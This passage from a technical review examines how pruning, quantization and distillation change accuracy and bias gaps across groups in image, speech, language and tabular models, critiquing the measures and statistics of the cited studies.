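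The gap was widest at 10% sparsity, which is odd because pruning at that level removes only the smallest weights. Stoychev and Gunes briefly retrained the pruned and clustered models but not the quantized one, so the retraining may have caused the change. They could have tested this by giving the uncompressed model the same extra training.

The CK+ test set is also small, with 384 images of 37 people. Judging by the accuracy figures, 240 of the images are of women and 144 are of men. Each clip supplied four images, three of them from its last frames, so one misread expression can count as three mistakes. At 10% sparsity, the average pruned model misclassified about 17 more images of women and about 9 fewer of men, and a handful of clips could account for that whole effect.

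The second collection, RAF-DB, has 15,339 varied images, 3,068 of them in the test set. The uncompressed model was 2.8 points more accurate on women than on men, and pruning never widened that gap. At 80% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen only from 82.5% to 81.7%. At 90%, it fell to 77.2%. Every group lost accuracy, but disparities shrank because the groups on which the model had been most accurate lost the most. Accuracy fell by about 8.5 points for African-American faces and 5 for white faces, on which the model had been less accurate to begin with. The gap between the youngest and oldest people shrank from 19 points to 15.

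Distillation may reverse some of the bias that pruning adds. The survey *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which Blakeney and colleagues pruned a network in stages and retrained it with distillation. Pruning increased bias, and distillation removed part of the increase. However, the researchers measured bias by how unevenly errors changed across image classes, not across groups of people.

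### Speech recognition

In *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied keyword spotting, in which a device listens for a small set of spoken words. They trained models on five datasets in English, German, French and Kinyarwanda, then pruned 169 of them with 72 combinations of settings each, for 12,168 runs.

They scored accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. To measure disparity, they divided each sex's accuracy by overall accuracy, took the logarithm of each ratio and added the absolute values. With two groups, the sum normally equals the logarithm of the ratio of the better group's accuracy to the worse group's. If men score 0.90 and women 0.85, the disparity is ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057.

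At 20% and 50% sparsity, the median change in disparity was close to zero. Above 50% it rose, especially when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during retraining, was low. At 90% sparsity and the lowest learning rate, median disparity rose by 0.18 and median accuracy fell by more than 0.5. Both changes were much smaller at a higher rate. Part of the rise in disparity may come from how it is calculated. If the scores in the example fell to 0.40 and 0.35, the gap would still be 0.05, but the disparity would more than double to 0.134.

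Under-representation is unlikely to explain these results. Four of the datasets had nearly equal numbers of recordings from men and women. In the fifth, Google Speech Commands, women supplied only 30% of the training recordings, yet its models were among the least affected by changes in the learning rate. (The researchers balanced the sexes in each training batch, which may have helped.)

Pruning also widened the gap between racial groups in a much bigger speech model that was not retrained afterwards. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compressed Whisper, a family of speech recognition models with 39 million to 1.55 billion weights. They set half the weights to zero, choosing them by the size of each weight multiplied by the typical size of its input. They measured word error rate, the number of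 wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

On Fair-Speech, a collection of 26,471 recordings from 593 people, pruning the largest model raised the word error rate by 7.89 points for Black speakers and 0.43 for Asian speakers, and barely changed it for white speakers. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew by 111%, which implies a rise from about 6.7 points to 14.2. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the gap in correction time grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. The gap in error rates still grew by 86% with a slower decoding method that considers several possible transcripts.

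Pruning's effect on the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's depended on model size. Pruning lowered this ratio by 56% in the smallest of five Whisper models but raised it by 35% in the second largest and 58% in the largest. The ratio fell in the smallest model because pruning increased the best-served group's error rate by a larger proportion. In the middle-sized model, the ratio fell by 2%, but the absolute gap between Black and Asian speakers' error rates grew by 52%.

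Quantization to 8 bits made little difference, with statistically significant changes in only 7 of 427 comparisons. Quantization to 4 bits mainly harmed the small models. With one 4-bit method, the smallest model's word error rate rose for all seven accents tested in another collection, Common Voice, by between 5.5 points for Canadian speakers and 13.2 points for African speakers. The quantized model also produced more transcripts that were far too long or kept repeating the same phrase. Among Yoruba speakers, the share of such transcripts rose from 1.2% to 6.3%.

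Distilled versions of Whisper had a smaller ratio between the worst and best groups in 21 of 27 comparisons, but their overall word error rates were higher in all 27. The smaller ratios therefore do not mean that the worst-served speakers got better transcripts. Distillation may also affect bias that error rates do not measure. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) measured stereotyped associations inside speech models and found that distillation generally increased gender bias and reduced age bias.

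Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed whole layers instead of individual weights. Their system passes speech through part of Whisper and then to a language model that writes the transcript. They removed up to eight of Whisper's 32 layers and retrained only the small component that connects the two models.

| Layers removed | Overall word error rate | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap (points) | Ratio |
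|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

With two layers removed, the overall error rate fell but the rate for Black speakers rose, as one would expect from the 2020 paper. But that rise was only 0.9 points, and the researchers trained each system once. Their significance test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for variation between training runs. The gap later widened to 24.5 points, which is much too large to dismiss on these grounds, although the ratio ended slightly below its starting value.

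Kolluri and colleagues conclude that accent gaps on Common Voice did not clearly widen. This is true of the ratio between speakers with Indian or South Asian accents and those with US accents, which fell from 1.42 to 1.39 after eight layers were removed, but the absolute gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points.

None of these experiments tested a commercial product. Whisper comes closest, because its largest model has more than four million downloads a month and many people share compressed versions of it. Ginjala and colleagues note that fairness audits of speech recognition typically test a full-precision model, even though the deployed version is often compressed. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2020 audit of five commercial systems, whose word error rates averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. That audit did not compare compressed and uncompressed versions, so it cannot show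 whether compression contributed to the gap.

### Skin tone in medical images

In *FairCompressAgent*, Guo and Shi (2026) compared 40 ways of compressing a classifier of skin conditions. The methods were pruning, quantization and low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. The classifier was VGG-11, an older type of image classifier, and the data was Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection of clinical images covering 114 conditions. They divided the images into lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3) and darker skin (types 4 to 6).

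For each condition, Guo and Shi compared the shares of light-skin and dark-skin cases that the model identified correctly. Their formula adds up the 114 differences, but the published gap for the uncompressed model, 0.2251, is almost certainly an average. If it were a total, the average difference would be only 0.2 percentage points per condition, which is implausibly small with so few images of each. The uncompressed model was less accurate for the lighter-skin group.

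The smallest gap among the 40 configurations was 0.2168, from a factorized model that needed 40% of the original storage. Adding quantization to that model raised the gap to 0.2365, above its value before compression. Ten configurations kept the gap at or below its value before compression while losing no more than one percentage point of precision. Five of these used factorization alone, two used factorization followed by quantization, and three used pruning followed by quantization. None of the 16 configurations that used only pruning or only quantization met both limits.

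The improvements are too small to mean much. On the test images, the best configuration reduced the gap from the uncompressed model's 0.2650 to 0.2562. The uncompressed model's gap on the validation images was 0.2251, and the difference between its validation and test gaps is more than four times as large as that improvement. All 40 configurations also included extra training, and no uncompressed model was trained further for comparison. The experiment also did not test ordinary compression, because every method chose weights partly by their estimated effect on each group.

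Evidence on vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, also comes mainly from studies of methods designed to be fair. *FairQuant* (2026) tests two small transformers on images of skin lesions and notes that ordinary low-precision quantization can reduce performance for the worst-served group. In *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025), removing over half of a transformer's input channels slightly improved fairness.

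### Why the results differ

The table compares the tests of ordinary compression.

| Study | Compression | Retraining | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Pruning, 95% | During pruning | Error rates | Age gaps widened; mixed by sex |
| Iofinova and colleagues | Pruning, 80–99.5% | During pruning, for much longer | Exaggeration score | Small rise up to 95%, larger above; little change with one attribute |
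| Stoychev and Gunes, CK+ | Pruning, 10–60% | Brief | Accuracy gap | Widened, but with few test subjects |
| Stoychev and Gunes, RAF-DB | Pruning, 10–90% | Brief | Accuracy gap | No widening by sex |
| Stoychev and Gunes, both | 8-bit quantization | None | Accuracy gap | Almost no change |
| Hutiri and colleagues | Pruning, 20–90% | Ten passes | Log ratio of accuracies | Little change up to 50%, then a rise |
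| Ginjala and colleagues | Pruning, 50% | None | Word error gap and ratio | Both rose sharply in the largest model |
| Ginjala and colleagues | 8-bit quantization | None | Word error rates | Almost no change |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Removing 2–8 of 32 layers | Connecting component only | Word error gap and ratio | Gap nearly doubled; ratio little changed |

The studies agree most closely on 8-bit quantization, which barely changed the gaps between groups in facial expression or speech recognition. Hooker and colleagues extended their conclusion about bias to quantization, but these results don't support that at 8 bits. One possible exception is a study described in the survey of biometrics, in which the racial bias of quantized face recognition models depended on whether the researchers used real or synthetic faces during compression.

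Sparsity alone is a poor predictor of how much pruning widens the gap between groups. The gap grew much wider in a Whisper model that had lost half its weights, but hardly changed in an image classifier that had lost 90%. A likely reason is that the image classifier was retrained extensively, while the Whisper model was not retrained at all. The best evidence for this comes from Hutiri and colleagues, who varied the learning rate at a fixed sparsity and found that disparity rose most when retraining restored the least accuracy. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence because the tasks, networks and groups also differ.

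Pruning can do harm even when average accuracy is restored. In the networks that learned all 40 CelebA attributes, exaggeration by sex doubled at 99% sparsity, even though accuracy was a point higher than without pruning.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to measure bias. In the layer-removal experiment, the absolute gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers nearly doubled, while the ratio barely changed. A study that reported only ratios would have found almost no effect, even though the model ended up making about one error for every two words spoken by Black speakers.

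## Experiments on language models and tabular data

In research on language models, "bias" can mean unequal error, as in the experiments on images and speech, or stereotyping. As an example of unequal error, a filter for toxic comments might flag harmless comments about Muslims more often than those about Christians. A model stereotypes when it links groups to traits or roles, for example by giving a higher probability to "Women are bad at maths" than to "Men are bad at maths". Compression can reduce one kind of bias and increase the other.

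WinoBias, a test of how models interpret pronouns, measures both stereotyping and unequal error. In "The plumber thanked the secretary because she had found the keys", "she" refers to the secretary, which fits a stereotype. If "she" is changed to "he", the pronoun still refers to the secretary, but the sentence now goes against the stereotype. Stereotyping is measured by how much accuracy falls on sentences that go against stereotypes, and unequal error by the difference in accuracy between men and women. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Quantization tended to increase the stereotyping gap but usually changed the gap between men and women by less than 3 percentage points.

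### Compressed versions of BERT

In an early study, *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, Xu and Hu (2022) tested distilled and pruned versions of GPT-2, an older text generator, and found that distillation consistently reduced toxicity and bias. They suggested that compression works as regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) objects that Xu and Hu used some ready-made distilled models, whose training they could not control, and that they ignored random variation between training runs.

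Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, compared quantization, pruning and distillation on BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models used to classify text. They quantized models to 8 bits after training. The pruned models had some of their weights removed during the initial training on general text, and the distilled ones were public models such as DistilBERT. The table shows three of the tests on the smaller BERT model.

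| Version | Stereotyped sentence more probable (race) | Toxicity ranking | Dialect pairs labelled differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 62.3% | 0.934 | 327 |
| Quantized, 8-bit | 62.1% | 0.933 | 374 |
| Pruned, 85% | 53.0% | 0.933 | 487 |
| Pruned, 90% | 59.6% | 0.932 | 333 |
| Distilled (DistilBERT) | 61.0% | 0.892 | 402 |

The first test, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. A score of 50% means no overall preference for the stereotyped version. The toxicity ranking measures the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that mentions an identity group. The dialect test counts the sentences whose sentiment label changes when the same meaning is written in African American Vernacular English instead of standard American English.

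Pruning 85% of the weights almost removed the preference for racial stereotypes but made the model treat the two dialects less alike. Anyone who ran only CrowS-Pairs would have concluded that pruning made the model fairer. However, the model with 90% of its weights pruned did much better on dialect than the one with 85% pruned, so part of the difference may be random variation between training runs.

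Distillation did the most damage in the toxicity test. The ranking score fell from 0.934 to 0.892 when the harmless comments mentioned identity groups, but only from 0.975 to 0.972 when the toxic ones did. The distilled model became worse specifically at recognizing harmless comments about these groups. Quantization barely affected this test, but it changed how the larger BERT model handled dialect. The total number of labels that differed between dialects rose only from 302 to 331, while the number that changed from positive in standard English to negative in the African American dialect more than doubled, from 72 to 156.

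Ramesh and colleagues conclude that compression generally harms fairness in English, but their multilingual results are mixed. In a test of hate-speech detection, they measured gender disparity by adding up how far each group's error rates were from the overall rates. Pruning 90% of a multilingual BERT's weights raised this disparity from 0.070 to 0.238 in Italian and lowered it from 0.181 to 0.054 in Portuguese. Pruning only 10% raised the Italian figure even more, to 0.260, so sparsity does not explain these changes.

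### Fairer models and weaker models

A model that has forgotten which words go together will have lost its stereotypes along with everything else. StereoSet, another test of stereotyping, tries to allow for this. It combines L, the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one, with S, the percentage in which it gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than an anti-stereotyped one:

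score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A perfect model scores 100. A model that chooses at random has L = S = 50 and scores 50, so a low score can mean strong stereotypes or poor language skills. Ramesh and colleagues rank MiniLMv2 as the most biased model. It is a distilled model that scored 53.9, against BERT's 70.3. But on CrowS-Pairs it gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 51% of pairs about gender and race, though in 72% of pairs about religion. Its low score seems to reflect very poor word prediction more than strong stereotypes. The poor word prediction could be a result of how MiniLM students are trained, since they learn to copy the teacher's internal attention patterns and not its word predictions.

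Measures of unequal error have the same weakness, because a classifier that is nearly useless for everyone has little room for disparity. In the English hate-speech test, an uncompressed XLM-RoBERTa model ranked a hateful post above a harmless one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 70% for its distilled version. Gender disparity was 0.004 for the uncompressed model and 0.032 for the distilled one, but this eightfold difference is weak evidence that distillation increased bias.

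Marcuzzi and colleagues ran several kinds of test on the same models, which makes it easier to separate fairness from weakness. These are their results for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, quantized with one common method:

| Test | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), accuracy | 63.1% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 42.6% |
| Stereotyped sentence more probable (RedditBias) | 73.4% | 73.3% | 72.9% | 66.7% |
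| Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions (BBQ), 0 = none | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Toxic continuations (BOLD) | 88.9% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 52.4% |

BBQ includes questions such as which of two people is bad at a task, where the text gives too little information to tell and the correct answer is that it is unknown. When quantized to 3 bits, the model seemed less stereotyped on RedditBias but more than three times as stereotyped on BBQ. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization lowered the probability of both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. They conclude that the model had become less certain, not less biased, and that its written answers are a better guide to its bias.

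A loss of general ability cannot fully explain the effect, though, because at 4 bits the BBQ score nearly doubled while general knowledge did not decline. The effect also depends on the model. Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion weights, scored 2.2 on BBQ before compression, 1.6 at 4 bits and 2.2 again at 3 bits.

The fall in toxicity helps all groups but does not reduce the differences between them, which rarely changed by more than 5 points. The most heavily quantized models also tended to produce fewer useful replies. These results are a reason for caution about the claim that compression improves fairness, because Xu and Hu based it partly on toxicity.

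### Quantized large models by group

A model's average bias score can stay the same while many of its answers change. This happens if, for example, 70 answers in 1,000 go from biased to unbiased and another 70 go the other way. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten models in five ways each and compared 5.1 million answers across 13 datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only 11.4% of the changes in average bias scores were statistically significant, and these were about as likely to be improvements as deteriorations. Even where the average had not changed significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped on BBQ and on a test of word associations, and 21% flipped in a set of multi-turn conversations.

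A flipped answer does not by itself show harm to a group. Most flips were in answers the model was already uncertain about. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed, while on most datasets fewer than 2% of the confident ones did. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of flipping.

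The number of bits mattered much more than the size of the model. Quantization to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of average scores, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights showed no steady trend with size. Quantization to 8 bits also did little harm in the image and speech experiments, but small speech models were more fragile at 4 bits.

The largest changes for particular groups may be random noise. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in one quantized model, and biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in another. Hua and colleagues say both changes occurred in the same model, but in their detailed results the first is for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and the second is for one with 0.5 billion. Averaged over the quantized versions of the larger model, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. Averaged over all models, they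 were −1.1% and +1.6%. The largest changes among 50 models and many groups would look dramatic even if quantization added only random noise. Testing the same models on new questions about the same groups would show whether the changes are real.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found little difference between groups in most of their tests. The main exception was a test in which models chose who should receive a benefit. Stronger quantization made the models more likely to choose someone rather than decline, and it increased the disparity in whom they chose, although this test had only 140 prompts. In a related test with yes-or-no decisions, quantization changed the probabilities by less than 2 percentage points. The two results are compatible because even a small change in probability, such as from 51% to 49%, can reverse a decision.

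The two studies seem to disagree about BBQ. Hua and colleagues report negligible effects on its average scores, while Marcuzzi and colleagues found a large rise in stereotyped answers from Llama 3.1, which both teams tested. The most likely reason is that they scored answers differently. Marcuzzi and colleagues let the model write an answer and read its choice from the text. Hua and colleagues calculated the probability of each possible answer, and the correct one, "unknown", got a probability close to zero. If the uncompressed model almost never chooses "unknown", quantization cannot make it do so much less often.

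### Pruned large models

Retraining large models takes a lot of compute, so engineers usually prune them after training. They run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to judge which weights matter least. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models. The table gives the results for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights, pruned with SparseGPT, a standard method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those removed.

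| Test | Uncompressed | 25% sparsity | 50%, any pattern | 50%, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.7% | 68.5% | 62.2% | 50.4% |
| Stereotyped sentence more probable (CrowS-Pairs) | 60.8% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 57.6% |
| Neutral answer given (BBQ) | 86.3% | 86.8% | 82.5% | 64.1% |
| Neutral answer given (UnQover) | 73.2% | 72.4% | 78.4% | 28.5% |

The fixed pattern zeroes two weights in every block of four. It is popular because chips can use it to run models faster, and here it raised the model's speed from 28 to 73 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The resulting model was the least biased as measured by CrowS-Pairs, but it was much worse at general knowledge and gave the neutral answer on UnQover less often than the 33% expected from guessing. The fixed pattern did far more harm than unrestricted pruning at the same 50% sparsity.

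BBQ and UnQover both give higher scores for neutral answers, but their results can differ. At 50% sparsity without a fixed pattern, the model gave neutral answers less often on BBQ and more often on UnQover. Neither result proves that the model stereotypes more or less. A model that picked between men and women at random would score badly without favouring either. One that always declined to answer would score 100% but be useless when the text does contain the answer.

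The choice of calibration data explains much of the damage. Proskurina and colleagues calibrated on 4,212 stereotype sentences containing only about 4,000 different tokens. Adding 256 ordinary dialogues raised the UnQover score of the fixed-pattern model from 28.5% to 42.5%. Calibrating on more varied text from the start would probably have made the drop smaller.

Their proposed remedy changes what the pruning method tries to preserve. For each layer, ordinary SparseGPT keeps the pruned output W′X close to the original output WX, where W is the original table of weights, W′ the pruned one and X the input. The new method uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, with inputs X₀ and X₁, and minimizes

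½‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ½‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − W′(X₀ − X₁)‖².

The last term penalizes any change in how differently the layer treats the two sentences. In a Llama 3.1 model at 25% sparsity, the UnQover score was 60.5% with this method, 35.6% with ordinary SparseGPT and 30.1% without compression. The doubling from the uncompressed score is puzzling because the method is designed to preserve the original behaviour. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama's answers changed so much because they were already uncertain before compression.

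*Less Is More?* (2025) tested three pruning methods on models that summarize opinions and found that removing more weights can make the summaries represent people's views less fairly, even while performance holds up. The choice of pruning method had more influence than the calibration data.

### Languages as groups

Speakers of a language can also be a group, often one with little training data. Those who speak under-served languages may need compression most, since computing power is often scarce where these languages are spoken. In a 2021 study of pruned translation models, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker called this combination of scarce data and scarce computing power the "low-resource double bind". According to a summary in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), they found that pruning preserved translation quality for common sentences but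 not for rare ones. Ramesh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mohammadshahi and colleagues as evidence that pruning can also amplify bias in multilingual translation.

Marchisio and colleagues quantized four multilingual models with 8 to 103 billion weights. With a simple 4-bit method, the largest model's scores fell by an average of 0.7% in languages written in the Latin alphabet and 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Korean scores fell the most, by 2.9%, while Spanish scores rose by 0.1%. A better 4-bit method, which sets the rounding levels separately for small blocks of weights, reduced the average losses to 0.4% and 0.7%. Scores fell more on harder tasks. In a model with 35 billion weights, 4-bit quantization lowered scores on school mathematics by 2.2% in English and 17.3% in Chinese.

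The amount of training data may matter more than the alphabet. The models' training data is not public, so Marchisio and colleagues used a large public collection of web text as a stand-in. The amount of text in each language accounted for 63% of the variation in losses under the simple 4-bit method. Japanese and Italian have almost equal amounts of text in that collection, and their losses were similar, at 1.4% and 1.2%. With only nine languages, this evidence is suggestive at best. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern among three low-resource languages in models shrunk by up to 92%, with smaller losses in languages where the teacher model had learned from more text.

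Human ratings showed far more damage than the automatic tests did. On 150 difficult prompts, judges rated the 4-bit version of the largest model 16.6% worse in French, 16.0% in Japanese, 7.4% in English and 4.6% in both Spanish and Korean. A 16% loss means that the 4-bit version won about 42% of comparisons instead of 50%. With 150 prompts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in twenty, so the order of the languages is unreliable. The ratings show little difference between Latin and non-Latin scripts, with average losses of 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean.

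Translation gives the clearest evidence of unequal losses. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models on 55 languages and published detailed scores for six of the languages. The table shows scores for translation from English with the quantization method that did the least harm overall, where higher scores are better.

| Language | Qwen3, 8 billion weights: full → 4-bit → 2-bit | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights: full → 4-bit → 2-bit |
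|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.7 → 85.6 → 83.7 | 85.6 → 85.4 → 84.2 |
| French | 80.8 → 80.6 → 79.2 | 81.0 → 80.9 → 79.8 |
| Polish | 78.6 → 78.2 → 72.5 | 82.9 → 82.4 → 81.0 |
| Bengali | 76.1 → 75.2 → 59.9 | 80.9 → 80.5 → 78.9 |
| Malayalam | 57.9 → 56.4 → 40.6 | 67.6 → 67.2 → 63.2 |
| Zulu | 42.0 → 40.6 → 37.7 | 67.5 → 67.1 → 58.7 |

At 4 bits, losses were small in every language, especially in the larger model. At 2 bits, the smaller model lost about 2 points in Japanese and French but 16 to 17 in Bengali and Malayalam. Marie and Fujita warn that these scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. The smaller model seems to have lost little in Zulu only because it could barely translate into Zulu before compression. The larger model, which was much better at Zulu, lost more in Zulu than in any other language.

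The number of bits alone does not determine how much a model's performance drops. When Llama 3.1 translated Bengali into English, its score fell from 72.2 to 68.0 at 4 bits but only to 70.2 at 2 bits. Another 4-bit method lowered it to 61.0. An average over methods would hide failures like this, which affect one language in one configuration.

These results help reconcile two studies that seem to conflict. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 with the same family of methods as in the table and found no extra loss in languages other than English. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, tested models with under 4 billion weights at 3 bits and found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. A large model under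 mild compression has spare capacity that a small model under severe compression lacks.

The evidence that calibrating on more languages helps is mixed. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that multilingual calibration gave the lowest average perplexity over ten languages. In Marie and Fujita's tests, calibrating on Bengali instead of English improved translation into Bengali by 3.1 points at 2 bits but made no difference at 4 bits.

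The type of task can matter more than the language. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, only a few of which process each word. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested such models after removing some of the sub-networks. In 9 of 40 comparisons, compression hurt other languages significantly more than English. Eight of those nine involved one task, writing descriptions of internet domains, where the average difference was 22.7 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the task, because a model can fail in other languages by leaving the opening phrase untranslated, which is impossible in English.

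### The Adult income dataset

Many lending and hiring models use tabular data, such as bank or census records, but few researchers have tested compression on it. (Ramesh and colleagues describe Hooker and colleagues' 2020 paper as a study of tabular data, but it used photographs.) In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, Dey and Kumar (2026) used Adult, a set of US census records labeled by whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, and treated earning more than that as approval for a loan. They distilled TabPFN, which has 53 million weights and processes the training records again for every prediction, into a student model with 8,546 weights. Accuracy fell only from 84.95% to 84.50%.

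Dey and Kumar measured the equalized-odds difference, which is zero when a model meets Hardt and colleagues' standard of equal error rates. They calculated the gap between the highest and lowest group true positive rates, did the same for false positive rates, and took the larger gap. This difference widened from 0.431 to 0.490 by race and narrowed from 0.093 to 0.080 by sex. The gap in approval rates also widened by race, from 0.240 to 0.256, and narrowed by sex, from 0.180 to 0.176.

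The groups are too small to support a conclusion about race. The test set has 2,000 people, and the audit included any racial group with at least 20. About 24% of people in the data have high incomes, so a group of 20 might contain five high earners. Changing the prediction for one of those five would move the group's true positive rate by 20 percentage points, more than three times the reported 5.9-point widening of the gap between groups. Even the rise in the true positive rate for Black applicants, from 0.474 to 0.632, is consistent with a change from 9 to 12 correct predictions out of 19. Measuring the gap between the highest and lowest rates among four groups adds to the problem, because small groups are the most likely to have extreme rates by chance.

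The improvement by sex is no more reliable. The test set includes 679 women, and about 11% of women in the Adult dataset have high incomes, which would be roughly 75 women in the test set. If the gap is a difference in true positive rates, a fall of 1.3 points corresponds to a changed prediction for about one woman.

Dey and Kumar's results are also inconsistent. They report that the true positive rate rose in every racial group they tested, but that the overall rate fell from 61.2% to 59.5%. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so this could happen only if the rate fell sharply among the few people in the excluded groups. More probably, the two sets of figures come from different versions of the model, or one contains an error.

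Two other studies gave large language models records like these as text and asked them to make decisions. Hua and colleagues changed the sex or race in Adult records and the sex or age in German credit records, and found that quantization had a negligible effect on bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared approval rates for men and women in 200 prompts based on Adult. Llama 3.1's gap was 6.1 points before compression, 13.8 with an 8-bit method and 0.2 with the 4-bit version of the same method. It would be odd if milder compression really did more harm, and the near-zero gap at 4 bits could mean that the model gave almost everyone the same answer.

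A better test on Adult would need little computation. Dey and Kumar used 10,000 of the dataset's 48,842 records because TabPFN works best with no more than that. The limit applies only to the records TabPFN learns from, so the other 38,842 could all serve as test data. This would raise the number of high-income Black applicants in the test from about 19 to nearly 400. At the measured speed of 0.84 seconds per prediction on a graphics card, TabPFN would need about nine hours. Repeating the distillation with several random seeds, and training the same small network without a teacher, would then show whether any widening comes from distillation, the size of the network or chance.

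## Why compression can cost some groups more, and tests of the explanations

Predicting whether compression will widen a gap between groups in an untested model requires knowing why gaps widen. Researchers have proposed three main causes. Compression may do more damage to groups that the model already fits poorly, a smaller network may lack the capacity for rare examples, or any disturbance may change predictions that were already close to the decision boundary. The same group often fits all three descriptions, so the most useful experiments are ones where the explanations predict different results.

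### A bound on each group's added loss

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, analysed what happens to a group's loss, the penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions that training tries to minimize. Write Lₐ(θ) for the average loss on group a when the network has weights θ, and Δ for the change that pruning makes to the weights. The group's added loss is

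R(a) = Lₐ(θ + Δ) − Lₐ(θ).

A Taylor expansion approximates this difference from the slope and curvature of the loss at the original weights:

R(a) ≈ gₐ·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHₐΔ.

Here gₐ is the group's gradient, which lists how fast its loss changes as each weight changes. Hₐ is its Hessian, a table recording how those slopes themselves change. The product gₐ·Δ is largest when the two point in the same direction, and then it equals the product of their lengths. The curvature term is largest when Δ points in the direction in which the loss curves upward most sharply. The curvature in that direction is the largest eigenvalue of Hₐ, written λₐ. Together these limits give the bound:

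R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ ‖Δ‖ + ½ λₐ ‖Δ‖² + a remainder of order ‖Δ‖³.

The size of the weight change, ‖Δ‖, is the same for every group, so the bound differs between groups only through the gradient and the curvature.

Group size affects the bound through the gradient. Training ideally ends at a minimum of the total loss, where the total gradient is zero. If group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, then 0.9g_A + 0.1g_B = 0, so g_B = −9g_A and B's gradient is nine times as long as A's. Suppose the gradient lengths are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the largest curvatures are 1 for A and 2 for B, and ‖Δ‖ is 0.5. Ignoring the remainder, the bound is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 for A and 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 for B.

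Pruning could still lower the small group's loss, because the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. If pruning moves the weights in the direction that raises the large group's loss fastest, the slope adds 0.05 to that group's loss and subtracts 0.45 from the small group's. Curvature can add at most 0.25 to the small group's loss, so it falls by at least 0.20. The small group's higher upper bound means only that its loss could rise more in the worst case.

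The worst case may also be far from typical. In a network with 11 million weights, a change in a random direction would usually have a first-order effect about 0.0003 times the maximum. The direction of the change made by pruning is not random, but it is not selected to maximize the effect either.

Other assumptions also limit the result. If the network fits its training data almost perfectly, both gradients are close to zero, so the smaller group's gradient is still small even if it is nine times longer. The proof that smaller groups have longer gradients covers only two groups. With three groups making up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, gradients of 3, −5 and 0 along a single direction also cancel when weighted by group size, and the smallest group has no gradient. Heavy pruning followed by retraining can move the weights so far that the remainder matters most. The gradients also cancel only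 if the model is at a minimum, and a model partway through federated training usually isn't.

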